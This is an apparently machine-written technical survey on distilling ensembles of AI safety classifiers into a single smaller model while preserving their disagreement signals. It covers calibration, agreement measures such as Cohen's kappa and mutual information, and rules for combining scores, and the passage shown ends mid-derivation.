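# Distilling an ensemble of safety classifiers into one smaller model while keeping its disagreement signals

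## Why safety classifiers are combined, and why the combination is then compressed

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, estimates the probability that a text or an exchange with a chatbot is harmful. Companies use these classifiers to screen chatbot prompts and responses, and users' posts on platforms. An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same input, and their combined score is often more accurate than any single member's. Inputs on which the members disagree are also good candidates for review by a stronger model or a person. But every member has to process every message, which makes an ensemble slow and expensive. Distillation reduces the time and expense by training one smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble's members, its teachers. Standard distillation teaches the student the combined score but not the disagreement, and a separate line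 of research tries to preserve both.

### Inputs, scores and thresholds

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training small guard models, treats a guard model as a function that takes a user's instruction and the chatbot's response and outputs the probability that the pair is harmful. If the response is left empty, the model scores the instruction alone. An operator can therefore place a guard model before the chatbot to screen prompts or after it to screen responses. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes both placements.

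Many classifiers return a score for each kind of harm. OpenAI's service, described in its *Moderation* documentation, accepts text and images and returns one overall flag, thirteen yes-or-no category flags and thirteen scores between 0 and 1. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. Guard models built from language models instead answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score from such a model, researchers divide the probability it assigns to "unsafe" by the sum of the probabilities it assigns to both words.

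The system flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) uses seven categories, each with its own threshold, 0.5 by default. A message passes as safe only if no category's score exceeds its threshold, and an operator can change any threshold without retraining the model. Raising a threshold lets through more harmful messages but flags fewer harmless ones. OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. Replacing an ensemble with a student may also require recalibration, since a threshold tuned on the ensemble's scores may not suit the student's.

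Researchers often compare classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. The area summarises both over all thresholds, and its best value is 1. A single classifier's score can vary widely between categories of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, both on text.

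### False positives and calibration

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier flags. Even a small rate matters because most traffic is harmless. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day flags 1,000 of them. If it also receives a hundred harmful messages and catches them all, ten of every eleven flags are still false alarms. A rate of 0.1% is realistic for a strict system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences for its chatbot Claude, compares classifiers set to refuse that share of a collection of ordinary chats. Open guard models can have much higher rates. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured 4.8% for Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard with 8 billion parameters, although they weighted their harmless prompts toward ones that resemble violations.

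A low false-positive rate is easy to reach by flagging almost nothing, so it needs to be read beside the miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that get through. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran ten open models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, six of them general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards. One general model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. Another, OLMo-2-7B, flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. Which is preferable depends on the use, and Hu expresses this as an expected cost:

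R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the share of traffic that is harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. When at most 5% of traffic is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of the general models even though it misses more than half of the harmful traffic, but this changes when λ is larger.

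Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the texts that a well-calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% are harmful. The usual measure, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies to guard models, is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort N predictions into M bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the share of correct predictions and the average stated confidence, and weight each gap by the size of its bin:

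ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |Acc(Bₘ) − Conf(Bₘ)|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

The six general models in Hu had an average stated confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. On benchmarks with no known overlap with the guards' training data, the four dedicated guards had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general models. Fitting a temperature for each model, a single number that softens all its scores, cut the general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This changed no decisions because it kept the scores in the same order.

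An ensemble's average score is easy to interpret only if its classifiers are calibrated similarly, so that 0.9 from one means roughly the same as 0.9 from another. Otherwise, an overconfident classifier pulls the average toward its own extreme scores, and part of the apparent disagreement between classifiers is only a difference in scale.

### Combining classifiers

Safety classifiers are combined partly because they make different mistakes. In Hu's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, which Gemma-2-9B correctly passed. OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children, which Gemma and Mistral flagged. A majority vote of Llama, Mistral and Gemma would still have flagged the harmless sentence, but their disagreement would have marked it for review. Another reason to combine classifiers is that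 a single one may not cover every type of harm. ShieldGemma, a guard whose policy covers four types, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in the same comparison, and many of the items it missed fell outside its policy.

*Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from Google, which combined three existing text classifiers, the public Detoxify model and two internal ones. Each had its own list of categories, and none matched the policy the researchers wanted to enforce. They fed the classifiers' 34 scores into a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and trained it on a small dataset labelled under the new policy. The forest returned four scores, for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 32.4% higher for hate and 57.2% higher for violence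 than that of the best of the three source classifiers.

Those gains are large, but the forest learned the target policy from labelled examples and the source classifiers had not, so the figures do not show how much plain averaging would have achieved. Some source scores were also higher for harmless text that mentioned particular groups. The first version of the ensemble inherited this bias, and Sturman and colleagues had to rebalance the training data to reduce it. Variety among an ensemble's members matters because the ensemble can cancel errors that they make independently, but not errors that they share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a classifier reading the chatbot's internal activations and a separate classifier model make more independent errors than two separate classifier models do.

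Other ensembles combine larger models. *Aegis* (2024) proposes an ensemble of language models that serve as content-safety experts, with a method for adapting the combination during use. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests four input guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The four guards together blocked more attacks than any one alone, but made the chatbot somewhat less useful on ordinary tasks.

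The four guards in that test have about 34 billion parameters in total, all of which must be held in memory. In Google's design, the forest on top has only on the order of a thousand parameters, so the classifiers below it account for nearly all the memory and computation. Running the classifiers in parallel avoids most of the added delay of running them one after another, but it needs more hardware. Even one classifier can be too large or too slow for some settings. According to da Cruz Filho and colleagues, current open guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

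### Distillation

In 2006, Rich Caruana and collaborators introduced model compression, which replaces an ensemble with one small model. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes how engineers pass unlabelled data through the large, accurate model, collect its scores, and train a small model on those scores instead of on the original labels. In the 2006 work, the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

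The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the teachers run. It needs no human labels, so an operator can in principle use large amounts of ordinary traffic. Ba and Caruana found that compression works best when the transfer set is very large and doesn't overlap with the teacher's training data, which the teacher has probably overfitted. They had no such data for one of their speech-recognition tests, in which a student with about 12 million parameters learned from an ensemble of nine networks with about 125 million in total. The student's error rate was 21.6%, compared with 23.1% for a similar network trained on the original labels and 18.5% for the ensemble. The student therefore closed about a third of the gap between the similar network and the ensemble.

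Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the technique and called it distillation. Their student model learns from soft labels, which are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers (hard labels). Soft labels preserve the difference between a text scored at 0.55 and one scored at 0.99, which hard labels would record as equally harmful. For an ensemble, the soft label is the average of the members' probabilities. In their main test, they trained ten speech models that differed only in their random starting weights. A single model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the ten averaged together 61.1%, and a distilled model 60.8%. The distilled model thus kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain.

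That result does not automatically carry over to safety classifiers. Hinton and colleagues attribute much of the value of soft labels to the relative probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, an image of a car is more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot, and the student learns from those small probabilities how the teacher generalises. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, a soft label is a single number and can't rank wrong answers. It still shows how close a case is to the boundary, and separate scores for each category restore some of the detail.

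### What the average leaves out

The central difficulty appears as soon as the soft label is an average. Suppose three classifiers score two messages, with invented numbers:

| Message | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight scene from a novel | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Request in coded slang | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The ensemble's average score is 0.60 for both the fight scene and the slang, so it flags both at a threshold of 0.5. All three classifiers treat the fight scene as a mild borderline case, but they disagree sharply about the slang, perhaps because classifier C's training data didn't include those terms. A student that reproduces the average perfectly would also flag both, but its scores wouldn't show which classifiers disagreed.

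To address this loss of information, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed training the student on the distribution of the members' predictions instead of the average alone. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, raised the same objection to averaging and gave the student a separate output for each member. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) adds that a student trained only on the average can no longer separate uncertainty in the models from noise in the data.

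Averaging hides less of the teachers' disagreement when their scores are extreme. In *Soft Labels, Hard Wins*, Keith Frazer, an engineer at the software company Superhuman, describes an ensemble of commercial language models that labels everyday writing. About 99% of their raw scores were above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the average worked like a vote count: 100% when all teachers agreed, 83% when one differed, and 66% when two did. Such an average shows how many teachers dissented, but not which ones. When teachers give graded scores, as in the table, the average no longer shows even the number.

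To avoid this loss, the student model has to match both the ensemble's verdict and its disagreement on each input, and run fast enough to justify replacing the ensemble. These goals conflict to some degree, because a small model has limited capacity and any extra output for disagreement uses some of it.

No published study appears to distil an ensemble of safety classifiers into one model while preserving both the ensemble's disagreement and its robustness to deliberate attack. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) comes closest. It describes a medical guardrail model trained from seven teachers, one for risk assessment and six for other capabilities. A routing rule assigns each training input to a single teacher, so no two teachers score the same text and there is no disagreement to preserve. The evidence therefore has to come from related research. Some studies distil guard models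 from a teacher's labels or scores, and others test methods for preserving an ensemble's disagreement on images and general text. The evidence on robustness comes from adversarial distillation of image classifiers.

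## How disagreement among safety classifiers is measured, and what it means

To train a student model to reproduce its teachers' disagreement, researchers must first express that disagreement as a number. They use several measures, which can rank the same inputs differently, and none of which identifies the cause of a disagreement. Two classifiers may disagree because of chance in training, different training data, different policies, or a text that people also disagree about. The cause determines whether more training data, a clearer policy or a human reviewer would help.

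### Votes and variance

In an invented example, five teachers score two inputs. All five give input A 0.6. Three give input B 0.95 and the other two give it 0.075, so both inputs average 0.6.

A threshold of 0.5 turns each teacher's score into a vote for "harmful" or "harmless". The simplest measure of disagreement is the minority share, the fraction of teachers that cast the less common vote. It is 0 for A and 2/5 for B. Pairwise disagreement is the fraction of teacher pairs with opposite votes. It is 0.6 for B, where six of the ten pairs disagree. Votes are easy to interpret, but they ignore how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 also give a minority share of 2/5, although the teachers barely differ.

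The variance of the scores takes distance into account:

Var = (1/M) · Σ (pₘ − p̄)², summed over the teachers m = 1 to M

M is the number of teachers, pₘ is the score from teacher m, and p̄ is the average score. The variance is 0 for A, about 0.184 for B and 0.0001 for the near-tie. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) divides by M − 1 instead of M, the usual small-sample correction, which gives 0.230 for B.

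Variance also depends on how confident the teachers are in general. Softening all five teachers' scores with a temperature of 2 lowers the variance of B from 0.184 to 0.084 without changing any votes. Variances from two ensembles are therefore comparable only if their members are similarly calibrated.

### Cohen's kappa

Votes and variance describe the disagreement on one input. Cohen's kappa describes how well two classifiers agree over a whole dataset, after subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

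κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers give the same verdict. The chance term pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged inputs at its usual rate but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two pairs of human annotators agreed at nearly the same rate but had very different kappas, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, the annotators agreed on 85.8% of chatbot responses, with a kappa of 0.714. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences taken from the web. They agreed on 85%, but their kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 50% agreement on the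 Arabic responses and 72% on the web sentences.

The effect becomes extreme when almost all inputs belong to one class. The *SalamahBench* annotators agreed on 98.1% of their labels for the variety of Arabic, yet kappa was 0.419. For this reason, some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), which rates models for satellite imagery, reports both kappa and AC1.

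The choice between kappa and AC1 matters for safety classifiers because harmful inputs are rare. Suppose two classifiers each flag 1% of traffic and share half of their flags. They agree on 99% of all inputs, but kappa is 0.49, while AC1 is 0.99. Kappa is more informative here because an operator cares mostly about the flagged inputs, where the classifiers often disagree.

### Mutual information

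Mutual information compares the uncertainty of the average score with the average uncertainty of the individual scores. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a score p is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. Malinin and colleagues use it to split an ensemble's total uncertainty into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) · Σ H(pₘ) + I

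The total uncertainty, H(p̄), is the entropy of the average score. The mean entropy of the individual scores estimates data uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input. Subtracting this mean from the total gives the mutual information, I, which estimates knowledge uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from what the teachers have not learned. If all the teachers give the same score, I is 0.

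| Measure | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.075, 0.075 |
| Average score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of minority votes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.184 |
| Entropy of the average score | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Mean entropy of the scores | 0.971 bits | 0.326 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.645 bits |

For A, all the teachers are equally uncertain. Malinin and colleagues expect this pattern where classes overlap and even a well-trained model can't reliably separate them. For B, each teacher is fairly confident but their predictions conflict, which Malinin and colleagues expect on inputs unlike the training data. About two thirds of the uncertainty in B comes from this disagreement.

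Mutual information and variance usually move together, but mutual information is more sensitive to differences near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.46 and 0.54 have the same variance as scores of 0.01 and 0.09, but the mutual information of the second pair is about six times higher because 0.09 is nine times 0.01. This matters in moderation because most inputs are harmless and score close to 0.

Gillis and colleagues cite evidence that the split becomes unreliable when an ensemble is small or its members' predictions differ greatly, because the average prediction may then be unlike any member's. Input B is such a case, as no teacher gave it a score near the average of 0.6. Gillis and colleagues also describe an alternative that compares the teachers directly, by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, over all ordered pairs of teachers.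 This average is about 2.07 bits for B and 0 for A. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the ensemble's size, but five teachers need only twenty.

### Chance and training data

Even classifiers with the same design, data and policy disagree. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. At least two of them gave opposite verdicts on 34.2% of the test texts, which came from four datasets. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of another classifier, the figure was 23.9%.

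The average pairwise disagreement was much lower, at 8.3% for the 35 versions and 6.9% for the 16. On texts with any conflict, about five of the 35 versions dissented on average. Adding versions can only raise the share of texts with any conflict, so five versions would conflict on fewer than 34.2% of texts. The test texts were also hard, with the reference model classifying 58% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the dataset. Ordinary traffic would probably cause less disagreement.

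Training data affects how strict a classifier is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from Alibaba, describes an experiment that started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples changed the model's verdict on some borderline texts from unsafe to safe.

Alibaba's researchers then used this effect to find borderline texts. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one was strict and the other loose. Each pair labelled the half it had not seen. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers replaced the label with "controversial", and they trained the final guard to predict "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The guard therefore learned a coarse form of disagreement, because the label doesn't record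 how far apart the two models were. The disagreement also reflects only a difference in strictness that the researchers created on purpose.

### Policies and contested inputs

Classifiers with different written policies can disagree even if each applies its own policy perfectly. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to simulate two annotators. They instructed "Alice" to treat weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat drugs as safe. For each annotator, they then fitted a simple model that predicted "unsafe" labels from concepts in the text. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. An operator could apply the same method to two guard models to check whether their disagreements reflect different policies.

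Measured accuracy depends heavily on policy, in this case whether prompts labeled "controversial" count as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, for a 4-billion-parameter model. If controversial prompts count as unsafe, the model scores 90.9 on the Aegis dataset and 67.9 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. If they count as safe, it scores 75.3 and 80.2. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, but the two datasets use different thresholds for labeling a prompt unsafe.

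Raters can still disagree about an input when they all apply the same policy. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and distinguished three reasons for disagreement. Some raters misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's reply, which calls for better instructions. Others disagreed because the policy was ambiguous, for example about whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful remark, which calls for a clearer policy. The third reason, a difference in values, is harder to resolve. For example, when a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot answered kindly and changed the subject, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

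Language models also disagree on such material. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, and every pair, including pairs from the same family, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

A contested input can resemble either A or B, depending on whose labels the teachers learned from. If 60% of annotators consider a text harmful and every teacher learned from all of their labels, each teacher should score it near 0.6, as with A. If each teacher learned from a different group of annotators, some may score it high and others low, as with B. The annotators disagree equally in both cases, but mutual information is high only in the second. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether disagreement among classifiers predicts disagreement among people, a question discussed in a later section.

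### When mutual information measures knowledge uncertainty

Mutual information measures how much knowing the teacher reduces uncertainty about its verdict. Suppose someone picks one of the five teachers at random and draws a verdict on B according to that teacher's score. The uncertainty about the verdict is 0.971 bits when the teacher is unknown and averages 0.326 bits when the teacher is known. The mutual information is the difference between the two.

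This difference reflects a gap in knowledge only if the teachers perform the same classification task. Malinin and colleagues treat the members of an ensemble as samples from one posterior distribution, the range of models that remain plausible given one set of training data. If the members disagree, the data doesn't determine which is right, and more data should reduce the disagreement.

Teachers with different policies don't meet this condition. Suppose B is a request for a pirated film, and three of the teachers' policies prohibit copyright violations while the other two don't mention them. With more training, each teacher would become more certain of its answer, and the scores would approach 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average would stay at 0.6, the mean entropy would fall toward 0, and the mutual information would rise from 0.645 toward 0.971 bits. If the five teachers shared one policy, more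 training should bring their scores together and push the mutual information toward 0.

Disagreement between policies may still justify a review, but the reviewer has to decide which policy applies. An operator who treats this disagreement as a sign that the classifiers lack training data could collect more, which would not help.

### An audit of three guard models

Widely used guard models do differ in this way. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, selecting sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. The guards were Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, which are of similar size and come from organisations on three continents. For most comparisons, the researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Over 308,308 sentences, kappa for each pair was:

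| Pair of guard models | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.301 |
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.604 |

Stranisci and colleagues attribute the split to the guards' taxonomies, the lists of harms each is meant to detect. Llama Guard has 14 categories based on Meta's usage policy, while MD-Judge follows an academic benchmark with 66 categories in six domains. The researchers also ran four older filters, which developers use to clean training data, and looked at 257,210 sentences that none of them flagged. On these sentences, 34.7% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property and 33.9% concerned privacy, while 75.1% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts, politically sensitive topics and sexual content.

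The guards flagged different kinds of harm, but differences between their category lists can't fully explain this. Qwen3Guard's policy also covers copyright violations and personal information, yet neither was among its most common categories. Llama Guard may interpret these harms more broadly, or its training data may contain more examples of them.

The guards also differ in strictness. Among sentences that mention men and that at least one filter had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 19.4% and Qwen3Guard 42.1%. With rates this far apart, kappa could not exceed about 0.50 on those sentences even if Qwen3Guard flagged everything that Llama Guard did. If an operator used these three guards as teachers, their disagreement would mix differences in policy, strictness and knowledge, and mutual information would combine them into one number.

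The guards can also all be wrong about the same sentence. In the sample of 500, the two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guards flagged. This figure is not an error rate for moderation, because the annotators were considering whether to remove text from training data, and the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. But all three guards flagged some sentences that an annotator wanted to keep, including a partisan complaint about immigration and voting. The guards' disagreement on such a sentence would be low, so their scores would give no reason to review it.

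### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Low disagreement means only that the teachers give similar scores. All five may score input A at 0.6 because it is ambiguous, or because none of them has learned a term that determines the correct label. They may also be confidently wrong. If a new slang term for a drug is missing from all their training data, they might each score a request that uses it at 0.02, with no mutual information and only 0.14 bits of total entropy.

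Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how an ensemble's disagreement relates to its shared error. They studied language models that predict the next piece of text, not classifiers. Their data covers 72 comparisons between public models and a series of small character-level models that they trained themselves. They divide the average member's avoidable error into two parts:

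L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

L̄ is the members' average loss, a measure of how poorly they predict, and L_ens is the loss of their combined prediction. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The difference L̄ − L_ens, which the researchers call the spread, is the improvement from combining the members. It is 0 when all members make the same predictions, so it also measures their disagreement. The rest, L_ens − E, is the error left after combining them, including every mistake they share. The researchers call it invisible because disagreement can't be used to detect it. Mutual information has the same limitation, because shared ignorance is included in the members' mean entropy and is therefore treated as data uncertainty.

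The study reports three power laws, in which N is the number of parameters in a model:

- Loss falls with size toward its minimum, as L(N) = E + A · N^(−η). The exponent η is between 0.19 and 0.31 for the public models.
- Spread also falls with size, in proportion to N^(−γ), but more slowly. The exponent γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20.
- Members lose spread when they share part of their training. The lost share is about 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445, where b is the amount of training before the members separate and T is the total amount.

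According to the second law, models ten times larger disagree 17% to 37% less. The invisible error falls faster, by about 32% to 53%, so disagreement reveals a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models. How quickly that share grows is uncertain because the researchers had to estimate E. The laws for spread and shared training don't depend on that estimate.

For the third law, the researchers took partly trained character-level models and continued training copies of them on the same remaining data in different orders. Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread that independently trained models would have. The formula predicts a loss of 82% if they separate with 10% of training left, but the researchers didn't test separation that late. The formula is wrong for copies that separate at the very end of training, because it predicts a loss of 86% when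 the copies are identical and have no spread.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains only small matrices added to it, reduced the spread further. Pairs of LoRA versions trained from a model that had completed 62.5% of its training kept only 9% to 18% of the independent spread. Pairs that continued training all their parameters from the same point kept 25% to 38%.

Rewarding disagreement directly during training raised the spread to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but it also made the individual models worse. Their higher loss offset 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the combined prediction was hardly better than without the reward, and in some cases worse.

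### Teachers that share a base model

These results matter for safety classifiers because developers usually build them by fine-tuning an existing language model. Teachers fine-tuned from one base model share its original training, so they probably share many of its gaps. Their disagreement is then likely to understate these gaps, and they may all misclassify prompts written to exploit a weakness of the base model.

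The percentages may not carry over to safety classifiers, which learn a new task, often with a new output layer, whereas the copies in the branching experiment continued with the same task and data. The 35 classifiers in Gomez and colleagues' study all came from one base model and still conflicted on a third of the test texts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a study that found good diversity among LoRA versions of classifiers, but it compared them with other models that shared a base, not with independently trained ones. None of these experiments compares safety classifiers from one base model with safety classifiers from several.

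Teachers that share a base model, a policy and a set of labels disagree for reasons that are easy to interpret, but they may disagree too little. Guard models from different developers are more varied, but their disagreement mixes gaps in knowledge with differences in policy. A reasonable compromise is to fine-tune several different base models on the same labels under one written policy. Mutual information then comes closer to measuring knowledge uncertainty, although it still misses any gap in the shared labels.

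## Training the student on the ensemble's combined score

Standard ensemble distillation combines the teachers' scores on each input into one number and trains the student to reproduce it. Developers run every teacher on a transfer set, calibrate the scores to a common scale, and combine them into training targets, often used together with human labels. The combining rule determines what the student learns, and the most common rule, the mean, discards the teachers' disagreement before training begins.

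### Collecting the transfer set and the scores

Ordinary traffic contains little harmful text, so developers usually also need other sources. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues assembled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and labelled them with a teacher model, Llama Guard 3. They removed any training prompt that also appeared in their evaluation data, and they took the evaluation labels from the original benchmarks. If they had also used Llama Guard 3's labels for evaluation, the results would have measured how well the students imitate the teacher, including its mistakes.

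Ba and Caruana found that a transfer set works best when the teachers have not trained on it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the same on general language tasks in *Unified and Effective Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*. They trained five copies of BERT on half of a dataset and distilled them into a student of the same size. When classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, the student was right 91.9% of the time if distilled on that same half, and 92.5% if distilled on the other half without its labels. A single model without distillation reached 91.6%, and the ensemble reached 93.7%.

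Scoring text that the teachers were trained on also hides disagreement, since teachers that have memorized the same labels give similar scores. Developers without fresh text can split the data into parts and score each part with teachers trained only on the others, a method called out-of-fold labelling. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) treats this as necessary to avoid overconfident soft labels.

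A student can learn something about a class that is missing from the transfer set. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set of a student that classified handwritten digits, and the student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised its score for 3 by a constant, it recognised 996. The student had learned about threes from the small probabilities its teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits. A single harmfulness score doesn't include a probability for each category of harm, so a safety classifier trained on it is less likely to recognise a category missing from its transfer set.

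The teachers need to label the training data only once. Llama Guard 3 took about 7.9 hours to label the 97,000 prompts on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so five teachers of that size would take about 40 hours. Storing each teacher's scores separately takes about 2 megabytes for five teachers and 100,000 inputs. Developers can then change the combining rule, or train a student that predicts disagreement, without running the teachers again.

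Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, call training on stored outputs offline distillation. They describe online distillation, in which the teacher and student train together, as more complex but often more effective. With an ensemble, online distillation would also require keeping every teacher in memory throughout training. The medical guardrail model in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* goes through both an offline stage and a stage in which the teachers assess the student's responses. A student that returns only a score writes no responses for the teachers to assess, so stored scores are enough.

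### Calibrating and combining the scores

To calibrate the teachers, developers can fit a temperature for each one on a small labelled dataset. They convert each teacher's score p into a logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divide it by that teacher's temperature, and convert the result back into a probability. A temperature of 2, for example, reduces a score of 0.95 to 0.81.

The next step is to combine the teachers' scores. Inputs A and B from the previous section show how much the combined score depends on the rule used. All five teachers scored A at 0.6, while three scored B at 0.95 and two scored it at 0.075.

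| Combining rule | Target for A | Target for B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean logit | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Averaging the teachers' probabilities gives inputs A and B the same training target, so the student can't learn that the teachers disagree about B. A majority vote also gives both inputs the same target, and it discards the uncertainty.

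The mean logit and the maximum give A and B different targets, but the student's score still doesn't show whether the teachers disagreed. An input that all five teachers score at 0.68 has the same mean logit as B, and one that they all score at 0.95 has the same maximum. Any rule that turns five scores into one number has this limitation.

For two classes, averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities and rescaling it, which Hinton and colleagues list as an alternative to the ordinary mean. Averaging logits gives extreme scores more influence than averaging probabilities does. If four teachers score an input at 0.3 and one scores it at 0.9999, the mean probability is 0.44 but the mean logit gives 0.76, so one overconfident teacher is enough to flag the input. Calibration therefore matters more when averaging logits. Anthropic's *Constitutional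 Classifiers++* averages the logits of two classifiers, and nearly equal weights worked best.

Taking the maximum of the teachers' scores suits teachers whose policies cover different harms, because one high score is enough to flag an input. It also adds up their false positives, so five teachers that each independently flag 1% of harmless inputs would together flag almost 5%.

Adding teachers doesn't always improve the target. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, the best student trained on an average of several teachers only matched the best student trained on a single teacher. The teachers were almost equally accurate, which left little to gain. The paper also suggests that an equal-weight average treats their disagreement as information even when it is mostly noise.

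### The training loss

The usual loss adds a term for the ensemble's combined score to a term for the human label:

L = (1 − λ) · T² · KL(p̄_T ‖ q_T) + λ · CE(y, q)

Here p̄ is the ensemble's combined score, q is the student's score, and y is the human label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two scores are equal. CE is the cross-entropy, −y · ln q − (1 − y) · ln(1 − q), which is small when the student gives a high probability to the correct label. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. For inputs without a human label, developers leave out the cross-entropy term.

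The subscript T marks scores softened by a distillation temperature, which is separate from the calibration temperatures. Developers choose one value, apply it to both the ensemble and the student during training, and set it to 1 afterwards. A temperature of 4 turns scores of 0.98 and 0.999 into 0.73 and 0.85, so the difference between them has more effect on the loss.

The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance. Training adjusts the student's logit z in proportion to the slope of the loss. At a high temperature, the slope of the KL term for two classes is approximately

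(z − v) / (4T²)

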